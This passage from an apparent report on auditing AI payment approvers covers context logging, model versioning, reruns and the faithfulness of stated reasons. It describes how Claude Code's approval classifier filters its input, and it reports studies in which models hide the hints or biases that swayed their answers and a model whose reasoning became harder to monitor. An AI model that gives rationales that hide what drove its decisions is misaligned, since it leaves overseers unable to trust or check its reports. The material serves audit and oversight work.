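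Missing documents are the hardest case because countless documents that never reached the model could have changed the verdict, and no record can list them all. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging what entered the model's context, including the identifiers and token counts of retrieved passages, instead of everything the agent could have queried. This is the right rule for establishing what the approver had, but an investigator trying to establish what it lacked also needs the query, the results, anything the harness dropped, and any errors. A company can also list the documents its policy requires for each kind of action, so that the harness writes "not found" when one is missing, just as the sample record has "None" for the phone call.

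### Copies, hashes and links

A company can store an item in full, as a hash, or as a link, and this choice determines what an investigator can do months later.

| Stored form | What an investigator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Read it, search it, check it against the policy, or give it to a model again | It takes space and may contain personal data |
| Hash | Confirm that a document from elsewhere is identical | Nobody can recover the text from it, and one changed character causes a mismatch |
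| Link | Open whatever is at that address now | The content may have changed or disappeared |
| Link to a fixed version, with a hash | Retrieve the original and confirm that it's the same | The other system has to keep its old versions |

*ContextNest* (2026), which describes a system for supplying documents to agents, gives an example that mixes these forms. An agent reads three documents from a numbered version of a collection, along with live tickets from the task tracker Jira. For the tickets, the log stores a hash of what Jira returned. An investigator could retrieve the three documents as the agent read them, but probably not the tickets, which the team is likely to have edited since.

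Copies of the input text rarely take up enough space to be a problem. An input of 20,000 tokens is roughly 80 kilobytes of English, so a thousand payment approvals a day would take about 30 gigabytes a year before compression. Much of that text is repeated, because thousands of approvals share the same system prompt, policy and tool definitions. The company can store each version of these once and refer to it by its hash. Privacy is a better reason for caution, since copies of invoices and messages contain personal data that the company may have to delete.

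Hashes work best when the harness hashes both the assembled request and each item in it. With only a hash of the whole request, an investigator who is missing one document cannot verify any of the others. Hashing only the separate items does not preserve their order, which the reshuffling experiment shows can decide the verdict. With both, the investigator can check each surviving item and then the arrangement.

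### What Claude Code's approver receives

An approver may receive much less information than the agent it reviews. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md (a file of standing project instructions), the company's settings for what to trust and what to block, and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups such as file reads. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

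Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them, planted in a file or web page. In the company's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. Giving it only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

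The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or made it up. When the agent runs a command to check whether a code repository is public, the classifier receives the command but not the result, as Anthropic notes in its configuration guide.

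Suppose the company had used this classifier for the Harlow Castings payment. The agent looks up the supplier's file, and the result shows that user ap-07 changed the bank details that morning. An investigator who saw this result a few lines above the approval in the session transcript would naturally conclude that the approver had ignored a warning, but Claude Code had removed the warning before the review. The record therefore has to state what the harness withheld and under which rule, such as "withheld by design: all tool results, all agent messages". It should use a different entry for material that the harness cut for length, because those cuts depend on the session and may differ from one approval to the next.

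The user's own instructions can also be lost from the classifier's input by accident. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats it as a reason to block, but Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the transcript at each check, and Anthropic warns that it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. The same command could then be blocked at first and approved later, and the command alone wouldn't explain why.

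The classifier sometimes receives more than its usual input. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs a status check itself and gives the classifier the result. Companies can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. Anthropic has widened the input over time. After the safety company Apollo Research ran test attacks against the classifier, Anthropic gave it information on whether a repository is public and on the state of the user's files, along with new rules for handling data. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An investigator therefore can't assume that an approval made last spring was based on the same input the classifier receives today.

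A developer's personal exceptions add to the company's rules and can override some of them, so two colleagues may get different verdicts on the same command. The command "claude auto-mode config" prints the rules in force, and a company could store that output with each session.

Newer versions of Claude Code make the approver's input harder to capture because they can ask Anthropic's server to review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. The harness on the user's computer then has no separate classifier request to save, and Anthropic's account of removing tool results covers only requests that Claude Code sends itself. The record should show whether the verdict came from a separate classifier request or from a review within the session's ordinary requests.

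Codex's reviewer, by contrast, receives tool outputs and the messages that the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. For the same payment, a Codex-style reviewer could have received the warning about the bank details, along with any hostile text in the tool results. The same text in a session transcript may therefore have reached one company's approver but not another's.

### The payment with one document missing

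Now change the invented record in one respect. The stored input contains the policy, the invoice, the order and the mandate, but not the supplier's file with the new account. Several different events could have produced that gap:

- The harness never looked for the file. The search log, if there is one, has no query for Harlow Castings.
- The search failed or found nothing, which leaves a query with an error or an empty result.
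- The harness found the file but cut it to stay within a length limit. A log of dropped items would include it.
- The approver received the file, and the logging code left it out of the record.

If the file never reached the model, the harness or its builders are mainly at fault. If it did, the model approved the payment despite the changed details, as in the original record, and the company also has a logging fault to fix.

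If there is no search log, the provider's token count may help show what the approver received. Suppose the provider reported 6,418 input tokens, but the stored texts total 5,630, leaving 788 unexplained. The accounting system's history still has the supplier's file as it stood at 14:02, which is 781 tokens long. The approver therefore probably received the file, although text added by the provider could also account for the gap.

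A hash of the whole request would be stronger evidence. The investigator could rebuild the request with the recovered file and hash the result. A match would show that the harness sent the file, provided the harness had hashed the request it sent. A mismatch would prove little, since an extra space or a different position for the file would also change the hash.

Suppose the company requires the approver to receive the supplier's file before it approves any payment to a changed account. Without a search log, token count or hash, an auditor can't tell whether this payment followed the rule. The auditor would also see no sign of the problem in the record, because a missing document leaves a blank field only if someone has created a field for it.

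## Recording the model version and re-running an approval

The sample record of the €48,000 payment lists the approver as "AI model, with its exact version and settings". A company that rents its model from a provider can fill in only part of that row. This matters most when an investigator wants to *rerun* the approval, which means giving the model the recorded input again to see whether it returns the same verdict. A rerun requires both the complete input and the original model.

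### What a model's name leaves out

A product name can cover several models. GPT-5.6, for example, is a family of three, and a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to the one called Sol. Such a name is an *alias*, which the provider can later point at a different version. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If a company's AI approver had used that alias, one version would have judged payments on 6 October and another on 8 October, but the log would have shown the same name for both.

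The release date of a new version doesn't establish when an alias began pointing to it, either. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, according to its *Models overview*. A customer started the thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* on OpenAI's developer forum to find out when "gpt-4o" had begun pointing to its August 2024 version.

A *snapshot* is a version that the provider promises to keep fixed. Using one removes the problem of moving aliases, but a version number doesn't identify everything that affects a response. The response depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and on the software and hardware that run them. *Fine-tuning* trains a copy of a model further on a company's own examples, so a fine-tuned variant can behave differently from the model it is named after. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower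 precision to save memory, which slightly changes the results. Two hosting companies can offer the same open model at different precisions under one name.

Changes to the software around a model can affect its output even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them, which had degraded their image understanding, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. An approver that used either model to read scanned invoices on 24 September could have misread an account number that it would have read correctly on the 26th.

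### Filters and fallback models

A harness sometimes gets an answer from a different model than the one it requested. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and a customer can have the API pass a declined request to another model. A harness that requests Claude Fable 5 may therefore get its verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the harness should log that name alongside the one it requested.

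A harness that receives its answer as a stream has to read to the end to get the right model name, because a classifier can stop the first model after it has started to answer. The opening event then has the first model's name, and the fallback's name comes later. After a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses lack the block that normally marks a switch, but they still include the model's name. In the Claude apps, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

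Without a fallback, a declined request comes back as a successful response with a stop reason of "refusal" and, usually, no content. The log should record this separately from a "deny" by the approver. People who build approvers are quite likely to encounter these refusals, because one category covers prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning. Anthropic's examples of such prompts include asking for a "reasoning" field in structured output, and it suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

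### What the customer can record

Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, every Claude model identifier refers to one fixed snapshot, even though the identifier no longer contains a date. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not changing the weights and configuration behind an existing identifier. The commitment doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

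OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one, "gpt-6-astra", with no date in its name. For the Chat Completions interface, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a field for the model used and another for the class of service that handled the request, which can differ from the one the customer asked for. It also describes an optional *system fingerprint*, a code for the configuration of the servers behind the model. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer who sent four requests to an older model got one fingerprint three times and another once. An investigator who finds a changed fingerprint may therefore learn only that a different group of servers handled the request.

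| Item | What a customer can record | What only the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The name sent and the name returned | The weights behind the name |
| Fine-tuned variant | Its identifier, base model and training examples | The resulting weights, if the provider hosts them |
| Precision | Whatever the provider publishes | The precision used for this request |
| Serving system | The time, the class of service and any fingerprint | Software version, hardware and load at that moment |
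| Safety filters | A refusal and its category | The filter's version and threshold |
| Fallback | The model that answered | The provider's default routing, where unpublished |

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also fill in the right-hand column by hashing the weights file and recording the precision, the serving program's version and the processor type.

When a provider hosts the AI approver, the customer has less information to record. Since 30 October 2026, for example, customers of OpenAI's Agents API have been able to turn on automatic review with a setting that doesn't name the reviewing model.

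### The bank chatbot and its ledger

An investigator also needs to know which version the company itself had put into service, with which prompt, and who had allowed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording this in one ledger, a time-ordered list of releases, configuration changes and sign-offs. Its example is an invented bank that fine-tunes a provider's model into BankGPT, an assistant for mortgage questions. The bank releases it to some of its web and mobile customers and keeps updating it. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. The records of what was running that day are scattered across training logs, configuration files and email threads.

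The ledger collects them as events with shared identifiers. The entries below are invented, but the kinds of event come from the paper.

| Date | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Approval | Risk committee allows version 3 for website customers |
| 4 March | Deployment completed | Version 3 goes live on the website |
| 19 March | Serving configuration changed | Prompt template 11 replaces template 10 |
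| 2 April | Rollout changed | Mobile customers get version 3 |
| 9 April | Approval | Risk committee allows version 3 for mobile customers |
| 20 April | Deployment completed | Version 4 replaces version 3 everywhere |

Suppose the customer used the mobile app on 5 April. The investigator takes the last deployment, configuration and rollout entries before that date and finds version 3 with template 11. The ledger also shows that the committee had not yet approved the assistant for mobile customers. The paper suggests that a regulated industry could require an approval entry before any deployment. A program that applied the same rule to rollouts would have flagged the 2 April entry.

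A date isn't always enough to identify the model version. A bank that releases an update to some customers first has two versions live at once, so the record of each conversation needs the identifier of the deployment that handled it. The payment approver's approval record should likewise include a deployment identifier that leads to its ledger.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that implements part of this design, and they leave studies of how auditors would use such a trail to future work. They note that a bank's staff would still have to work out why a customer got particular advice.

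The bank's ledger also has no record of changes made by its provider, such as a change to a safety filter. The paper proposes that each organisation in the chain publish signed references to its own records, with version identifiers and hashes but without the confidential content. Until providers do that, a company can at least copy the relevant entries from a public changelog into its ledger.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

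A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks a token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

Re-running an approval can give a different output partly because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's output depends on a vast number of such sums, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

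*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this variation comes mainly from the way servers process customers' requests in groups, called *batches*. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits its sums differently for different sizes. The same request can therefore get a different result at midnight than at 14:03, even though nobody has changed the model. Many engineers had blamed the thousands of calculations that a graphics processor runs in parallel, which may finish in a different order each time. But when the lab's researchers multiplied the same two random matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, they got the identical result every time.

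To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the calculations that depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

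The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. The lab had done little to optimize it. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. Its developers describe the result as high-throughput. Identical output still requires the same software version and type of processor, so the company has to record both.

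These fixes help a company that runs its own model. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider. OpenAI offers a *seed* setting, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, but doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* gives the same caveat for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud and adds that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable. Customers can't set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra.

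The Feynman answers diverged only after 102 tokens, which suggests that a one-word verdict may be more stable than a long text. An approver that reasons at length before its verdict has more places to diverge, and different reasoning could lead to a different decision.

### What 100 reruns establish

Suppose the company sends the recorded input for the Harlow Castings payment to the same model 100 times and gets 83 approvals and 17 refusals. Another 100 reruns would give a slightly different count. The standard error of the approval rate is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 74% to 89%. With 1,000 reruns and the same proportion of approvals, the interval would narrow to 81–85%.

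Under the conditions of the reruns, the company's approver passes this payment roughly five times out of six. The approval was therefore not a rare result, and other payments to changed accounts have probably passed in the same way. The verdict is also unstable, since two reruns picked at random would disagree 28% of the time (2 × 0.83 × 0.17), far more often than decisions on identical packets did in Bounite and Iklassov's experiment. A company could have a person review payments with such divided verdicts.

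The 83 approvals show how often the model approved across the reruns, but they don't explain why it approved in the original run. It may have overlooked the new account or given it too little weight against the matching invoice, and it may have approved for different reasons in different reruns. Rerunning without the supplier's file would show whether the file affects the approval rate, but not whether it affected the original decision.

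The interval also covers only chance variation between reruns. It doesn't account for differences between the reruns and the original run, such as an infrastructure update or a change in the current date, which some providers add to the prompt. If none of the 100 reruns had approved the payment, the approval rate under the rerun conditions would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The investigator should then suspect that the recorded input is incomplete or that something about the model has changed. But the original approval could also have been a rare outcome, since an approver that handles thousands of payments will sometimes produce a result with a 1% chance.

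Reruns need a few precautions:

- The investigator disconnects the payment gateway, so that an approval can't send the money again.
- If the approver looked things up during the original review, the harness returns the recorded results instead of searching again.
- The investigator spreads the reruns over a day or more, so that they meet different server loads.
- Fallback stays off. Otherwise one declined rerun could send the following ones straight to another model, because Anthropic's API recognises a conversation by a hash of its content.

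### Checking which model answered

For a closed model, the name in the response is the provider's own statement, and the customer can't inspect the weights to confirm it.

The strongest check is to reproduce the recorded text exactly, which requires weights that the investigator can run and a server that gives repeatable output. If the rerun matches token for token, the same model very probably wrote the original. A match over a 300-token rationale would be hard to get by accident, but a match on the single word "approve" is almost worthless because nearly any model could have produced it. A mismatch is weaker evidence that a different model wrote the text, since a different processor or software version could also cause one.

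The company can test a closed model only through its behaviour. It could send its approver the same invented payments every day and count the approvals. If one borderline payment passed 83 times out of 100 on Monday and 60 times out of 100 on Tuesday, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such comparisons. The company would know to within a day when something changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, a new filter or new serving software. A steady count is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because two models can agree on the test payments and differ on real ones.

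Log probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens it considered, would reveal smaller changes with fewer requests. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface can return them for some models, but not for GPT-6 Astra.

### When the provider retires the model

OpenAI plans to stop serving six dated snapshots on 11 December 2026, including gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16, according to the website Private DevOps. Requests for them will then return an error. Fine-tuned variants remain available only until OpenAI deprecates their base models, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

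OpenAI's list of models gives shutdown dates for some models, so a company with a disputed approval can check for one and finish its reruns before then. In some cases, OpenAI sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for one customer after that date. Microsoft retires models on Azure on its own schedule, so a snapshot may remain available there for longer, but with different serving software.

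Once the model is no longer available, an investigator cannot measure how often it would approve the payment. They can still read the stored input, confirm that it contained the new account, and check the verdict against version 14 of the policy. Running the successor model on the same input helps determine whether the successor would repeat the mistake, but it is poor evidence about the old model.

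For its largest payments, a company could run the approver 20 times on the day of the decision and record how many runs approved the payment. If 17 did, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate would be wide, from 64% to 95%, but the company would still have the measurement after the model was no longer available. A company that runs an open model can archive the weights with the serving software and its settings, and rerun the approval for as long as it has a suitable processor.

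## What the AI approver's stated reasons prove

The approver's stated rationale stays readable after the provider retires the model. For the €48,000 payment, it was "Invoice matches order 1730. Amount is within the mandate." Both sentences are true, but neither mentions the new account. A field called "rationale" can hold any of three kinds of text, and how much these sentences prove depends partly on which kind they are.

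| Text | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, or *chain of thought* | The model writes it step by step before its answer | The verdict may not depend on it |
| Summary of the reasoning | The provider returns it in place of the original | It may omit the step that mattered, and the customer can't compare the two |
| Justification | The model writes it as part of its answer, often after the verdict | Text that follows the verdict can't have caused it |

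Each token a model writes depends only on the tokens before it, so a justification written after the verdict is weak evidence of what caused the verdict. If the company's output format puts the "verdict" field before the "reason" field, the model has already written "approve" when it starts on the reason. The sample record doesn't show which kind of text its two sentences are. A company should store the kind of text with the rationale, and whether it came before or after the verdict.

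### What providers return and withhold

Most companies that rent a model never receive its raw reasoning. Anthropic returns only a summary, along with a *signature*, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the harness sends back unchanged in later turns. Some models, including Claude Mythos Preview, omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

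Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. A company's logs could therefore contain the model's own reasoning for one approval and a summary for another made a few months later, with nothing in the text to show which is which.

OpenAI's hosted reasoning models follow the same pattern. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users get only a summary of the reasoning, for safety. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff confirms that the o3 models may not return even a summary, particularly when the request includes tools. However, a company that runs one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models itself can see the raw chain of thought, according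 to OpenAI's guide to handling it.

A log can also look fuller than it is. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger McCanna looked for the model's reasoning in a session Claude Code had saved on his computer and found a 600-character signature but no text. The signature takes little space to store, but only Anthropic holds the key, so it would help an investigator only if Anthropic agreed to decrypt it.

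Developers have reasons to withhold a model's chain of thought, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to give qualified outsiders access anyway. They cite as precedent a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which participating developers shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms. A company with one disputed payment has no such arrangement with the developer.

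### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can't tell a model's true reasons from its output alone, so they test its explanations by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's text mentions the hint. If it doesn't, they call the reasoning *unfaithful*, meaning that it doesn't reflect what drove the answer.

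*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues built a bias into the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion from a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and a note in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking rationale is not evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

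Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs on 498 questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A company therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another, or that a larger model will mention hints more often.

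The figures also depend on how researchers measure them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. The DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. When Young scored the same 10,276 influenced answers with three automatic methods, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

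Young's keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The data don't establish this, since a final answer is shorter and has less room for such remarks. Either way, the result matters for approval records because providers withhold the reasoning, which is more likely than the final answer to contain the real influence.

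### A judge that gives reasons

The experiment closest to an AI approver's work is in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026). Six models each compared two texts and returned the number of the one they judged better, with a short reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, such as "old (1950)" to one and "new (2025)" to the other. Then they swapped only the labels and asked again, so a judge that assessed only quality would have kept its verdict.

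On a set of factual explanations, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30%, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71%, and its reasons never mentioned them either. On the factual set, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37% and 32%.

The study used older models and 100 pairs of texts per dataset, and choosing the better essay is a vaguer task than applying a payments policy. But the judges left the kind of record that many approvers leave, a verdict with a sentence or two of reasons. An auditor looking for date bias would have found almost no sign of it in most of the models' reasons.

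### Is an omission a false reason?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, so omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation untrue. They replaced the chain of thought with three dots in cases that the hint test had marked unfaithful. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the written reasoning contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

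They also asked the models the same question many times. If a model leaves out the hint only for lack of space, some attempts should mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it came close to 90% for one small model and stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference.

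I think the distinction is right, but the 90% is less reassuring for an investigator than it sounds. If each attempt has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but an approval record holds only one attempt. The result does suggest an easy step for an investigator who has already rerun the approval 100 times, which is to read all 100 rationales. If some of them mention the new account, it is at least among the things the model considers, even though the original two sentences omit it.

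Models can also omit what influenced their answers when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models, given ordinary questions, justified biased answers without disclosing the bias.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell, from a model's reasoning or actions, what it did and why.

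Some of the tests resemble the hint experiments. OpenAI makes a controlled change to the task and uses a second model to detect from the reasoning whether the change influenced the answer. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty, and often left out the evidence the second model needed. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar, longer length.

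The gap didn't close in two sets of tests. In both, the inserted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". In one of the two, a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the inserted information more often than Sol's did. A customer sees only the answer and perhaps a summary, so they might be slightly better off with Astra on questions like those, even though its reasoning is less informative.

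OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Matching an invoice to an order is probably one of the easier tasks for such a model. If the model can do it without writing anything down, any reasoning it does write is less likely to have been necessary for its decision.

Other developers report mixed results. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits but reports that faithfulness improves in more powerful models. Each company runs its own tests, so the results can't be ranked, and none of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

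### People misreport their reasons too

People can also be wrong about the reasons for their choices, so a defender of AI approvers can fairly ask why anyone should expect better from a machine than from a clerk. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody gave its position as a reason.

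In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they hadn't chosen. People missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature found only on the face they had rejected.

These studies concern quick choices with little at stake, and a clerk working through a checklist may explain decisions more accurately. Still, the studies show that human reasons are not a gold standard that AI approvers fail to meet. Companies never relied on the clerk's account alone, which is why they ask for a phone call or a second signature before a payment, so that someone else can check it.

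If clerks' and AI approvers' explanations are both unreliable, both need corroboration. The AI approver is riskier in one way because the same model may judge every payment in the company, and an unreported habit, such as favouring recent dates, then affects all of them. But it is also easier to test, because an investigator can rerun the model on the same file with one line removed, which isn't possible with a clerk who has already seen the file.

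### Findings that someone can check

A free-form rationale lets the approver choose what to mention. The company can take that choice away by requiring one finding for each criterion in its policy. Each finding must quote a passage of the input and name the document it came from, and the approver must write the findings before the verdict. Suppose the approver had returned this for the Harlow Castings payment:

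| Criterion in version 14 | Finding | Quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches an order | Met | Order 1730: "castings, €48,000.00" |
| The amount is within the mandate | Met | Mandate: "supplier invoices up to €50,000" |
| Someone phoned the supplier after any change of account | Met | Supplier's file: "new details confirmed by phone" |

The format requires the approver to make a statement about the phone call, which the original two sentences left out. That statement can still be wrong, but others can now test it.

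Findings written before the verdict can influence it, but they may not. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a small study of three models, found that the answers of some depended on their written steps, while a Gemma model reached high accuracy without relying on them. *RFEval* (2026) splits faithfulness into two testable properties. The reasoning and the answer must take the same position throughout, and a change to the reasoning must carry through to what follows.

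For a policy with clear criteria, the company can secure the second property by having the model write only the findings and an ordinary program approve the payment if every finding is "met". The findings then cause the verdict, because the program uses nothing else. Young describes a similar method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into code and a program works out the answer, and notes that it fails on open-ended questions that are hard to translate into code. The company's method has the same limit. The model still decides the findings, and its finding on a criterion such as "nothing about the request looks suspicious" remains a judgment whose causes nobody can see.

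Short findings, each with a quotation, are also closer to the kind of explanation Anthropic suggests asking for, so its safety classifiers may be less likely to decline the prompt.

### Checking the quoted passage

In the first test, a program looks for the quoted words in the stored copy of the document named in the finding. Then a person or a second model reads the passage and decides whether it supports the finding.

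In the example, the program searches the supplier's file for "new details confirmed by phone". If the words aren't there, the approver made them up, and the harness can block the payment. The search costs almost nothing, so the company can run it on every payment.

The second step catches quotations that are real but don't prove what the approver claims. The quoted words might come from a 2023 note in the supplier's file about an earlier account. Or they might come from the invoice, where the fraudster wrote that the new details had been "confirmed by phone", so the only evidence of the call is a claim by the person asking for the money. Each finding therefore has to name its document, and the policy should specify which documents count as proof of a call.

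A second model is faster than a person at this step but makes errors of its own. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to decide whether a text mentioned a hint, and it agreed with their own reading 80% of the time. For large payments, a person should read the passage.

### Removing the passage and rerunning

The passage check establishes that a reason is true. It doesn't establish that the reason mattered. For that, the investigator removes the passage from the stored input, reruns the approval, and compares the approval rate with that of the unchanged input. Here are invented results for the payment, starting from the 83 approvals in 100 reruns:

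| Change to the stored input | Approvals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Order 1730 removed | 9 |
| Mandate removed | 80 |
| Notice of the new account removed | 97 |

Without the order, the approver almost always refuses, so the stated reason "invoice matches order 1730" names something that the verdict depends on.

The mandate's effect is less clear. The difference of 3 approvals has a 95% interval from about 14 percentage points fewer to 8 more, so although the approver's stated reason was true, the mandate may have had no effect or a moderate one. Reliably detecting a drop of 5 points would take roughly 1,000 reruns of each version.

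In the last row, removing the notice raises approvals by 14 points (interval about 6 to 22). The reruns alone couldn't show whether the approver had overlooked the new account or given it too little weight. This result suggests too little weight, because the notice did lead the model to refuse about one time in seven, though the policy required refusal every time. The original rationale doesn't mention the notice.

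Several things can spoil the test:

- Removing a passage also moves everything after it, and Bounite and Iklassov showed that order alone can flip a verdict. Replacing the passage with one of similar length is safer. The investigator could keep the notice but date the change three years earlier, much as Marioriyad and colleagues swapped their labels.
- The same fact may appear twice. If the invoice also gives the mandate's limit, removing the mandate changes little, even if the limit mattered.
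- The model may react to the gap. A policy that requires an order would lead to refusals whenever the order is missing, whatever the order said.

Like any rerun, a removal test can only show how the approver tends to behave. It also requires the original model, while the passage check requires only the stored input. A company that wants to know which parts of its input the approver responds to should run removal tests on a sample of payments while the provider still offers the model.

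### What the original two sentences are worth

The company's record contains no criteria and no quotations. Both sentences pass the passage check, since order 1730 is for the same amount and the mandate covers it. They therefore show that the approver had true grounds available for part of its decision. If the order had been for €4,800, the first sentence would have been false, and the company could have proved an error without knowing its cause.

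The stated reasons are also evidence of what reached the model. The model could hardly have produced the number 1730 by chance, so the sentence shows that some text with that number was in the input. In the version of the case where the supplier's file is missing from the stored copy, a rationale that mentioned "the change at 09:12" would have shown more firmly than the token count did that the approver had received the file.

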